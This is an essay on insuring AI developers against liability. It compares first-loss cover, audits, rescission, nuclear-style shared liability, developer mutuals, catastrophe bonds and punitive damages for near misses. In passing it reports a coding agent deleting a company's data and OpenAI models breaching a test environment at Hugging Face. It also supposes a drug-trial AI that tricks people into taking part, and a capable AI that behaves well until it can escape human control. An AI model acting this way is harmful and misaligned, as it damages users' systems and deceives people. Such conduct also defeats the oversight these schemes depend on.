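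Anesthesia offers a more encouraging precedent. When premiums rose, American malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims records and used them to develop safer practices. Insurers then cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted those practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that many people credit the project with much of this improvement, though without a comparison group it is hard to separate its effect from that of other medical advances.

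First-loss cover would make it easier for an insurer to hold an AI company to safe conduct, because the insurer would learn about small failures that might warn of larger ones. A company with a $250,000 deductible has little reason to tell its insurer about a $50,000 mistake. With first-loss cover, it has to report the mistake to get paid.

### Terms for an AI policy

An AI insurer can write some of these lessons into its contract. Most AI policies are private, so it is often unclear whether anyone already uses a particular term.

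| Contract term | Problem it addresses | Known use in AI insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Audit against a standard | The insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones | AIUC requires certification under its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Cover for a named model version | The company switches to a riskier model | Unclear |
| Notice of major changes | The insurer doesn't know that the risk has changed | Unclear |
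| Repricing during the policy | The company does more, or riskier, business at the old price | Munich Re's aiSure premium rises with use |
| Incident reporting | Claims arrive too late to serve as a warning | aiSure customers report regularly |
| Rescission | The company lied to get cover | Unclear |

AIUC-1 is the most developed of these tools. Its auditors check an AI agent's safeguards and the company's procedures, and the agent must reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. One prescribed safeguard against false answers is a filter that checks whether the source material supports a response. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. ISO 42001, an older international standard for managing AI, requires companies to test reliability but sets no minimum score.

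AIUC writes this standard and sells the insurance that depends on it, so it has a reason to ask for safeguards that prevent claims, but also a reason to keep the standard easy enough for customers to meet. Trout and colleagues, whose report AIUC staff led, acknowledge that they have a conflict of interest when comparing AIUC-1 with its rivals.

A larger limitation is that AIUC-1 has no requirements for the companies that provide the underlying models. An auditor could use it to check a company like Anysphere, which built the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data, but an insurer could not learn from that audit whether Anthropic had trained the model well.

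Even a good audit describes a system only on the day of the test. In the earlier safeguard example, the developer gained about $3.3 million for each month without the safeguard. If it removed the safeguard just after a quarterly test and restored it just before the next, it would gain $10 million while its insurer paid an extra $12.5 million in claims. Unannounced tests would make this harder.

### Keeping up with changes

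An insurer could avoid covering an unfamiliar model by naming the version in the policy. A new version would then have no cover until the insurer had reviewed it. This might suit a hospital that uses one model for one task, but it would be a nuisance for a developer that updates its models every few weeks. The developer might delay an urgent security fix to avoid losing cover. Two companies can also run the same version with different filters and give it access to very different things, which the version's name would not show.

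In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) prefers a policy that covers the developer's whole operation and requires a new review after a major change, such as training a new frontier model, publishing a model's weights, or finding abilities beyond those the insurer evaluated. The policy would cover smaller updates without a new review.

The insurer depends on the developer to report changes and faults. A developer that expects a higher premium has a reason to decide that a change is minor. It also can't report a fault it hasn't noticed, as when filters did not run on Anthropic's contractors' conversations for months. A contract can define some triggers precisely, such as the amount of computing used in training, but a loosened safeguard is harder to define.

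Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get this information about deployers from the model's provider. With the customer's agreement, OpenAI could tell an insurer which version a company uses, whether its content filters are on, and how often its agents take actions such as moving money. The insurer wouldn't need to rely on the customer's memory or honesty, but only because the provider is a separate company. If the customer were OpenAI itself, the insurer would be relying on OpenAI's reports about its own conduct.

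Reviews also need to affect the price. Weil compares AI cover to workers' compensation, which pays for employees' injuries. An employer pays a premium based on its expected payroll, and the insurer adjusts the bill at the end of the year to match the actual payroll. AI insurers could use the number of tasks instead of payroll.

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for the premium. The insurer multiplies the average cost of a failure by the chance of failure per use and the amount of use, adjusts for the system, the industry and the risk of many customers failing together, and adds a profit margin. Suppose an agent fails once in a million tasks, each failure costs $50,000 on average, and a deployer expects to run 40 million tasks a year. The expected loss is $2 million. With a profit margin of 20 percent and no other adjustments, the premium is $2 million divided by 0.8, or $2.5 million.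 If the deployer runs 60 million tasks, it owes another $1.25 million at the end of the year.

This charges the company for growth, but it rewards care only if the insurer can measure the failure rate. The report suggests estimating that rate with realistic tests, since records of past claims go out of date quickly. Tests work well for common failures. But if an agent fails once in a million tasks, a test of a million tasks has about a 37 percent chance of finding no failures. The agent may also meet situations at work that the testers never thought of.

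Trout argues that even a crude premium based on sales or use has some value, because it discourages a company from expanding a dangerous business so quickly. Under first-loss cover, such a premium would stop the developer from profiting by signing up users who cost more in claims than they bring in, but the developer could still profit by dropping a safeguard.

### Reports and penalties

An insurer learns from claims about harm that has already happened, sometimes years late. Requiring companies to report incidents could also reveal near misses, such as an agent that tried to delete a database and failed. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a detailed investigation of both the technical fault and the company's decisions before settling a major claim. They warn that without logs of what the agent did, the person assessing the claim may have little evidence beyond the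 customer's account.

A company may still prefer not to report a near miss. Nobody pays it to do so, and the report could raise its premium or help someone sue it. Aviation gives people who report safety problems some protection from punishment and removes their names, and it receives tens of thousands of reports a year. Anonymous reports would help AI insurers estimate how common a failure is but not identify careless customers, so they are better for setting the general level of premiums than for supervising a company.

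Rescission is meant to deter lying, but for ordinary claims it is a milder penalty than it looks. Suppose the developer in the safeguard example says the safeguard is on when it has removed it. The insurer charges $100 million, the cost of the claims it expects with the safeguard, but the actual claims come to $150 million. If the insurer discovers the lie and rescinds the policy, it returns the $100 million and the developer pays the $150 million. The lie has then cost the developer $50 million and earned it $40 million, so lying is profitable on average unless the chance of discovery is above 80 percent.

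If the contract instead let the insurer keep the premium and refuse the claims, discovery would cost the developer $150 million, and a 27 percent chance of discovery would be enough to hold it to safe conduct. Cyber insurers already have similar leverage, because a lapsed or misrepresented security certificate can lead to a dispute over whether they must pay. Rescission is also much harsher after a rare, large loss, because the returned premium is tiny compared with the claim.

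Harsh penalties that let an insurer refuse claims can leave injured people unpaid. They also give the insurer less reason to check its customers at the start. Mortgage insurers, for example, examined many loans only after borrowers had defaulted.

### Who should do the checking?

According to CSIS, the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers can't verify what customers tell them. Beazley, a London insurer, now asks companies structured questions about how they govern AI, but it can't confirm from the answers alone that a safeguard exists or works. Restricted models are even harder to assess. Anthropic limited access to its model Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, and analysts at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

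CSIS recommends four remedies:

- a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports and compulsory reports of severe ones;
- a working group of state and federal officials to review AI exclusions and make insurers declare what they cover;
- a federal backstop for catastrophic losses;
- licensed private organizations that would verify AI systems against agreed standards.

The last of these would help most with supervision, because an insurer could rely on the verifier's findings instead of employing its own AI experts. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five such organizations in a pilot program that begins in July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and verification would count in their favor in court. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS study.

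Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 crisis, companies selling mortgage securities shopped around for a favorable credit rating, and Weil expects AI developers to do the same. CSIS replies that governments would license the verifiers, and that Connecticut's law forbids verifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they check, as a bill in Ohio would. Weil doubts that a government without the expertise to judge AI systems could tell when a verifier was being too lenient.

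Weil would give the job to insurers, who could hire the same experts but would lose money if those experts were wrong, which gives them an advantage over a paid auditor. But mortgage insurers also stood to lose money, and before 2008 they still competed to approve loans within minutes. A lenient insurer can win customers from stricter rivals before it has to pay for its mistakes. Weil accepts that having money at stake isn't enough, and would also require insurers to hold adequate capital and insured companies to bear part of each loss. Pure first-loss cover doesn't meet the last requirement, because it leaves the company with no share of an ordinary claim.

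### A few large customers

The failures of cyber insurance may be less relevant to the largest AI developers, because there are so few of them. A cyber insurer might have thousands of customers, each too small to justify a thorough inspection. Suppose such an inspection costs $500,000 and reduces claims by 10 percent. It would save the insurer $10,000 on a deployer with $100,000 a year in expected claims, but $4.2 million on the developer with $42 million in expected claims. Trout makes this argument for concentrating cover on a few developers, and cites nuclear power as an industry where insurers inspect a small number of plants closely.

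An insurer would still need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the developers. Trout suggests that an insurer owned by the developers could borrow their engineers, as the nuclear industry has done. Those engineers would know where to look for problems, though they might hesitate to criticize a company they hoped to work for. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can examine a developer's internal evidence when the developer agrees to it, as Anthropic did.

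An insurer can demand such access when the customer needs a policy, and small AI companies often do. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe AI vendors that buy insurance to win contracts with large businesses and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, which sells to such vendors, but it is easy to believe that a vendor would accept an audit rather than lose its biggest customer.

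If an insurer asks to see its training records or wants to delay a release, a developer as rich as Anthropic can refuse and go without first-loss cover, or insure itself through a captive. The companies most worth inspecting can therefore refuse most easily. In response, Trout proposes a law requiring the leading developers to buy catastrophe cover from an outside insurer.

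## Who pays for harm above the insured layer?

A mortgage lender can't lose more than the loan, interest and costs, but an AI developer's liability has no such limit. If the damages exceed everything the developer owns, either the victims go uncompensated for the rest or the government pays it. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Even a company that could pay might not have to compensate victims in full. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

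### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* analyzes companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Like the developer facing a $1 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example, such a company takes too little care, because it can't lose more than it has. It also does too much of the risky activity and has little reason to buy liability insurance.

Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The measure prevents $50 million of expected harm a year but saves the company only $5 million, because the company can lose only its $1 billion. Now suppose the law makes the company insure the other $9 billion. A fair premium is $90 million a year without the measure and $45 million with it. The company then saves $45 million in premium and $5 million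 in its own expected loss, for a total of $50 million, which equals the expected harm the measure prevents.

This works only if the insurer notices the measure and lowers the premium. If it doesn't, the company still saves the same $5 million, because the policy covers only harm that exceeds the company's assets. Trout notes that Weil prefers this kind of cover. If a policy paid the whole $10 billion at a fixed premium, the measure would save the company nothing.

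Trout says studies of environmental harm provide strong evidence of the problem, and cites Boomhower's 2019 research on drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Beard showed in 1990 that limited assets can occasionally have the opposite effect and encourage a company to spend more on preventing accidents. If the company later goes bankrupt, the money it spent on safety is no longer there for victims to collect, so they have in effect paid for part of the safety. But this effect is small when bankruptcy is unlikely, so it does little to offset the problem for rare catastrophes.

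### Are the leading developers judgment-proof?

To see whether AI developers fit this description, Trout asked in 2025 how a sudden $20 billion liability would affect each of them. Twenty billion dollars is roughly the most liability insurance any company can get by combining policies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and would almost certainly survive. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if they could raise more money, which would depend on whether the disaster had scared their investors.

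Developers' finances have changed quickly since then. Based on Mowshowitz's estimate of its cash, Anthropic would now probably survive a $20 billion judgment. A $500 billion judgment would still ruin Anthropic and could exceed the net assets of one of the four giants.

Trout concluded that inability to pay wasn't the industry's main problem, after expecting to find that it was. Besides its current assets, a large company stands to lose its future profits, and its managers stand to lose control of the business. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of a major accident. A race for market share, overconfident founders and safety research that rivals can copy seem to matter more.

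This is a reasonable objection to focusing on assets, but it also weakens the case for first-loss cover. If putting another $20 billion at risk would hardly change how Altman or Musk behaved, leaving their companies exposed to a large uninsured loss might not change it much either. But Trout's answer rests on intuition, and a company's lenders and shareholders may care about a $20 billion loss even if its founder doesn't.

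A developer may also expect the government to rescue it, as happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Economists call the resulting carelessness charity hazard. Trout thinks both US parties increasingly regard AI companies as critical to the economy and national security. Even without a bailout, the government might contain the damage, support the victims, or give the company loans and contracts that help it recover.

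A disaster could also turn the public and regulators against the industry, making generous treatment less likely. Trout found little sign that the government ended up paying for the companies responsible for the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, although they did rely on its emergency response. That case suggests that a developer shouldn't count on a bailout when everyone knows who caused the harm.

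### How nuclear power companies share a loss

The United States has had a scheme for losses larger than a company can insure since 1957, the year MGIC opened. The Price-Anderson Act makes the owner of a nuclear reactor responsible for all damages that courts award to the public after an accident, even if a supplier was at fault. It divides the cost as follows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

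- Private insurance pays the first $500 million for each plant site.
- The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme then share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
- A surcharge of up to 5 percent can raise the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor.

Together these total about $16.3 billion, which is also the legal limit on the industry's liability for the accident. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything more, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

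As with first-loss cover, insurance pays first, but the owners of all the reactors then share the next layer, instead of one owner bearing it alone. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of harm. The insurer pays $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion comes to $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. For the reactor that had the accident, the owner owes the same $100 million, or 1 percent of the harm. The owner also loses the use of the plant, which is a strong reason to prevent accidents. An AI developer whose model harms strangers would lack that reason, because it would still have its data centers.

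Owners pay their shares only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait just over four years for the full $9.5 billion. No US accident has required these payments. The worst, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost at once, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

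A much larger accident could cause more damage than the scheme covers. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar US accident would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, since the shared layer would apply to each of the three reactors. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it protects the industry from the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters say the scheme guarantees victims money they might not get, or would get more slowly, from ordinary lawsuits.

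The same disagreement arises over AI. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, treats nuclear power as a successful precedent and argues that developers should be strictly liable for certain catastrophes, with compulsory insurance and a limit on what they owe. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, replies that such a limit makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. A limit weakens the incentive to prevent the largest harms. Regulators can also write rules that make a reactor safe, whereas Weil thinks nobody yet knows how to do that for advanced AI.

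### A mutual owned by developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for the leading AI developers. The insurer would set safety standards, have members review one another's accidents, and pool their safety research. The developers would pay through premiums and the capital they put in.

Mutual insurance is much older than nuclear power. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, and Trout and colleagues credit it with encouraging people to build in brick. A mutual's members benefit when claims fall, so they have a reason to pay for safety research that a single developer might leave to its rivals. They can also elect the board, which Trout thinks would help them restrain an overconfident founder who wanted to release a dangerous system.

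American reactor owners became much better at policing one another after Three Mile Island. They set up an institute to inspect plants, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that now insures only the institute's members and uses its inspections to set premiums. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by sharing damaging information with the regulator. The owners were already buying liability insurance from a pool of ordinary insurers when the accident happened, so Trout takes the later improvement as a sign that mutuals do better.

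The nuclear mutual provides the property insurance that plants must carry for cleaning up their own sites, while the pool of ordinary insurers still covers harm to the public. This weakens the comparison, because the mutual's success is evidence about companies protecting their own property, and members might try less hard to prevent harm to strangers. The regulator also became stricter after the accident, so it's difficult to say how much of the improvement came from the mutual.

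The main weakness of a mutual for AI is that it would have so few members. If five developers shared a $10 billion claim equally, each would pay $2 billion, and the one at fault would pass $8 billion to its rivals. The mutual would have to inspect its members well enough to make up for this. Developers would therefore have to show their closest competitors how they train and protect their models. They would also have to avoid using the mutual to fix prices or keep out smaller companies.

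### Shared liability

Friedman would make other developers pay only when the developer that caused a catastrophe couldn't pay for all the harm. If a developer with $50 billion caused $150 billion of harm and had no insurance, the others would pay the remaining $100 billion. A rival that accounted for a quarter of the others' combined risk would owe $25 billion.

The threat of that bill should make developers watch one another. They might agree on outside audits or share safety tools, and Friedman suggests that they could form a mutual to prepare for the cost. The developer at fault would still have as much reason to be careful, because it would have to spend everything it had before the others paid. But Friedman isn't sure that it should have to go bankrupt first, since bankruptcy might interrupt important safety work or let a less careful company buy its technology. The law could instead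 make the other developers start paying once damages reach a fixed amount, and treat their payments as loans to the developer at fault.

Friedman would estimate each developer's riskiness from figures such as its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These figures measure a developer's size better than how careful it is. A developer that spent heavily on safety would owe as much as a careless one of the same size, so the spending would only lower its chance of causing the catastrophe itself.

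It is also unclear how much developers would change their behavior because of a payment they might never have to make. Congress made reactor owners share liability in 1975, but Trout points out that the owners set up neither a mutual nor an effective way of policing themselves until after Three Mile Island. A disaster large enough to bankrupt one developer would also probably hurt the others' sales and share prices, leaving them with less money just when they had to pay, so several might fail together.

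### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide the money instead. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an AI Frontiers essay, proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modeled on those that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the money pays for the harm, and the investors lose some or all of it. Because the money is set aside in advance, payment to victims doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

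Reti and Weil guess that a bond would lose an average of 2 percent of its value a year, and that investors would want another four to six times that amount to compensate for the uncertainty. The developer would then pay 10 to 14 percent a year, or $50 million to $70 million for $500 million of cover. The owner of a single reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for the same amount of nuclear liability insurance, but insurers have decades of experience with reactors.

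To reward care, the developer's payment would depend on an independent index of its safety practices. The incentive would then depend largely on the index's accuracy. Reti and Weil suggest that an industry consortium or a standards authority could compile it. If developers controlled the consortium, they would have an interest in lenient grades, which is also Weil's criticism of auditors whom developers choose and pay.

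The bond contract must also define what counts as a catastrophe. It could require a court judgment, which would be accurate but could take years. It could use a measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of computing power, which would allow quicker payment but might not reflect how much harm the model did. Or the bond could pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a set total, which would avoid disputes over who was responsible but reward a careful developer less.

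Even if all this worked, the bonds would cover very little at first. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, perhaps growing to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. An AI disaster would also probably drive down AI stocks, so investors would lose money on their bonds and stocks at the same time. Some could protect themselves by betting against technology companies, but others might not buy the bonds.

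A developer with first-loss cover could also use a bond to pass on the loss it was supposed to bear as an incentive to be careful. The contract would therefore have to limit the bond to losses above that amount, just as US rules stop mortgage companies from hedging the share of risk they must keep.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts can order a company to pay punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm it caused. Weil would use them when an AI system did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe too large to insure. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it could still afford to. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. The damages would reflect both their injuries and the harm a deceptive system might have done elsewhere.

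OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows how this might work. The models did limited damage, but Weil argues that the same failures, weakened safeguards and a breached test environment, would be involved in the worst disasters. A court could estimate how likely such a failure was to cause a catastrophe and charge OpenAI for that risk. It would have very little data, and two courts could reach very different figures.

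The punitive damages a court needs to award depend on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss. If that loss is $20 billion, they could account for a catastrophe of $20 trillion, which is more than the pandemic cost the United States. With ten near misses per catastrophe, they could account for only $200 billion.

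Near misses might be rare for the most dangerous systems. Weil acknowledges that a more capable AI could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, since admitting to one could cost them billions. Punitive damages would therefore work best for accidents that outsiders could detect, as Hugging Face did.

### Compulsory cover for catastrophes only

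These proposals mostly deal with losses that insurers don't cover. Trout would also have insurance cover part of these losses. Under Trout's "narrow, deep and restrictive" mandate, the law would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialized mutual, but let them decide whether to insure against ordinary accidents. The developers couldn't satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner, because no outsider would then have a reason to inspect them.

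Trout leaves ordinary accidents out of the mandate because market forces already discourage them and insurers have begun to cover them voluntarily. But optimistic founders are the least likely to buy enough cover against a catastrophe, so Trout thinks this cover must be mandatory.

This is nearly the opposite of MGIC's design, because it would insure the worst part of a loss and need not insure the first. The two approaches compare as follows:

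| | First-loss cover | Compulsory catastrophe cover |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gains protection from ordinary claims; gives up protection from a disaster | Gains protection from a disaster it could survive; gives up the choice to go uninsured and refuse inspection |
| Insurer | Gains a low limit and frequent claims to learn from; gives up much of its reason to study disasters | Gains premiums on very large policies and the power to inspect; gives up a low limit and useful claims data |
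| Injured people | Gain a reliable source of payment for small claims; give up extra money after a disaster | Gain billions of dollars of extra money after a disaster; give up insured payment for small claims, unless the developer buys other cover |

If the premium were fixed, catastrophe cover would give a rich developer less reason to prevent the covered losses, as high limits did in the earlier example of five policies. The mandate therefore depends much more than first-loss cover does on the insurer's ability to judge a developer's safety and set the premium accordingly.

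Weil also favors compulsory insurance but doubts that premiums would reflect the most extreme risks. Like the mortgage insurers before 2008, an AI insurer would have little reason to charge for a disaster far beyond its own capital. Trout points out that European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5 percent confidence, so they should fail only once in 200 years. But an insurer could meet that standard and still be unable to pay for a catastrophe expected once in 1,000 years. A law requiring catastrophe cover would need a stricter capital requirement for insurers.

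Insurers would also have to set a price without past disasters to guide them. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the federal government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests doing the same for AI. That could show how much insurers disagree, but not who was right. Trout accepts that insurers struggle with dangers nobody has identified, but doubts that any other institution does better.

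### Combining the layers

First-loss cover and Trout's mandate apply to different parts of a loss, so both could apply to one developer. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar three-layer stack: compulsory private insurance, a shared industry pool and federal reinsurance. The invented example below adds a layer that the developer must bear itself.

The developer has $50 billion after paying its premiums and is liable for all the harm. It is not allowed to insure or hedge its layer from $0.5 billion to $10 billion. A mutual and a catastrophe bond cover the next $10 billion. After that, the developer must spend the rest of its assets. Five other developers then contribute up to $20 billion each, and the federal government has promised to pay anything more.

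| Layer of the loss | Who pays | $1bn loss | $30bn loss | $500bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $0.5bn | First-loss insurer | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| $0.5bn to $10bn | Developer | $0.5bn | $9.5bn | $9.5bn |
| $10bn to $19.5bn | Developers' mutual | $0 | $9.5bn | $9.5bn |
| $19.5bn to $20bn | Bond investors | $0 | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| $20bn to $60.5bn | Developer's remaining assets | $0 | $10bn | $40.5bn |
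| $60.5bn to $160.5bn | Five other developers | $0 | $0 | $100bn |
| Above $160.5bn | Federal government | $0 | $0 | $339.5bn |

The developer pays half of the $1 billion loss and $19.5 billion of the $30 billion loss. It could have paid both in full without insurance, so here the layers mainly protect the developer. The developer also pays the same $9.5 billion whether a loss is $10 billion or $20 billion, so only the mutual and the bond investors have a direct financial reason to keep a loss from growing within that range.

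The $500 billion loss takes all of the developer's $50 billion with or without these layers, so the layers don't give the developer more to lose in a catastrophe. They do raise the amount victims can collect before the government pays anything, from $50 billion to $160.5 billion. They also put other companies' money at risk, which gives those companies a reason to inspect the developer beforehand.

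Taxpayers would still bear 68 percent of the loss. A government promise can also make private companies less careful. The federal program for terrorism insurance shares insurers' losses, and Trout cites evidence that it has created more moral hazard among insurers than similar programs in other rich countries. The program charges insurers only after an attack, and at essentially flat rates.

The government could instead charge the developer in advance. If the $500 billion loss had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, a fair charge for the government's layer would be about $340 million a year. A developer that halved that chance would save $170 million a year, provided the government could detect the reduction.

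Weil's punitive damages could serve the same purpose without a yearly charge. If there were 100 near misses for every such catastrophe, a court would need to add about $3.4 billion to the damages for each near miss to account for the government's $339.5 billion. A developer with $50 billion could pay that. If there were only five near misses per catastrophe, the court would need to add about $68 billion to each award, which is more than the developer owns.
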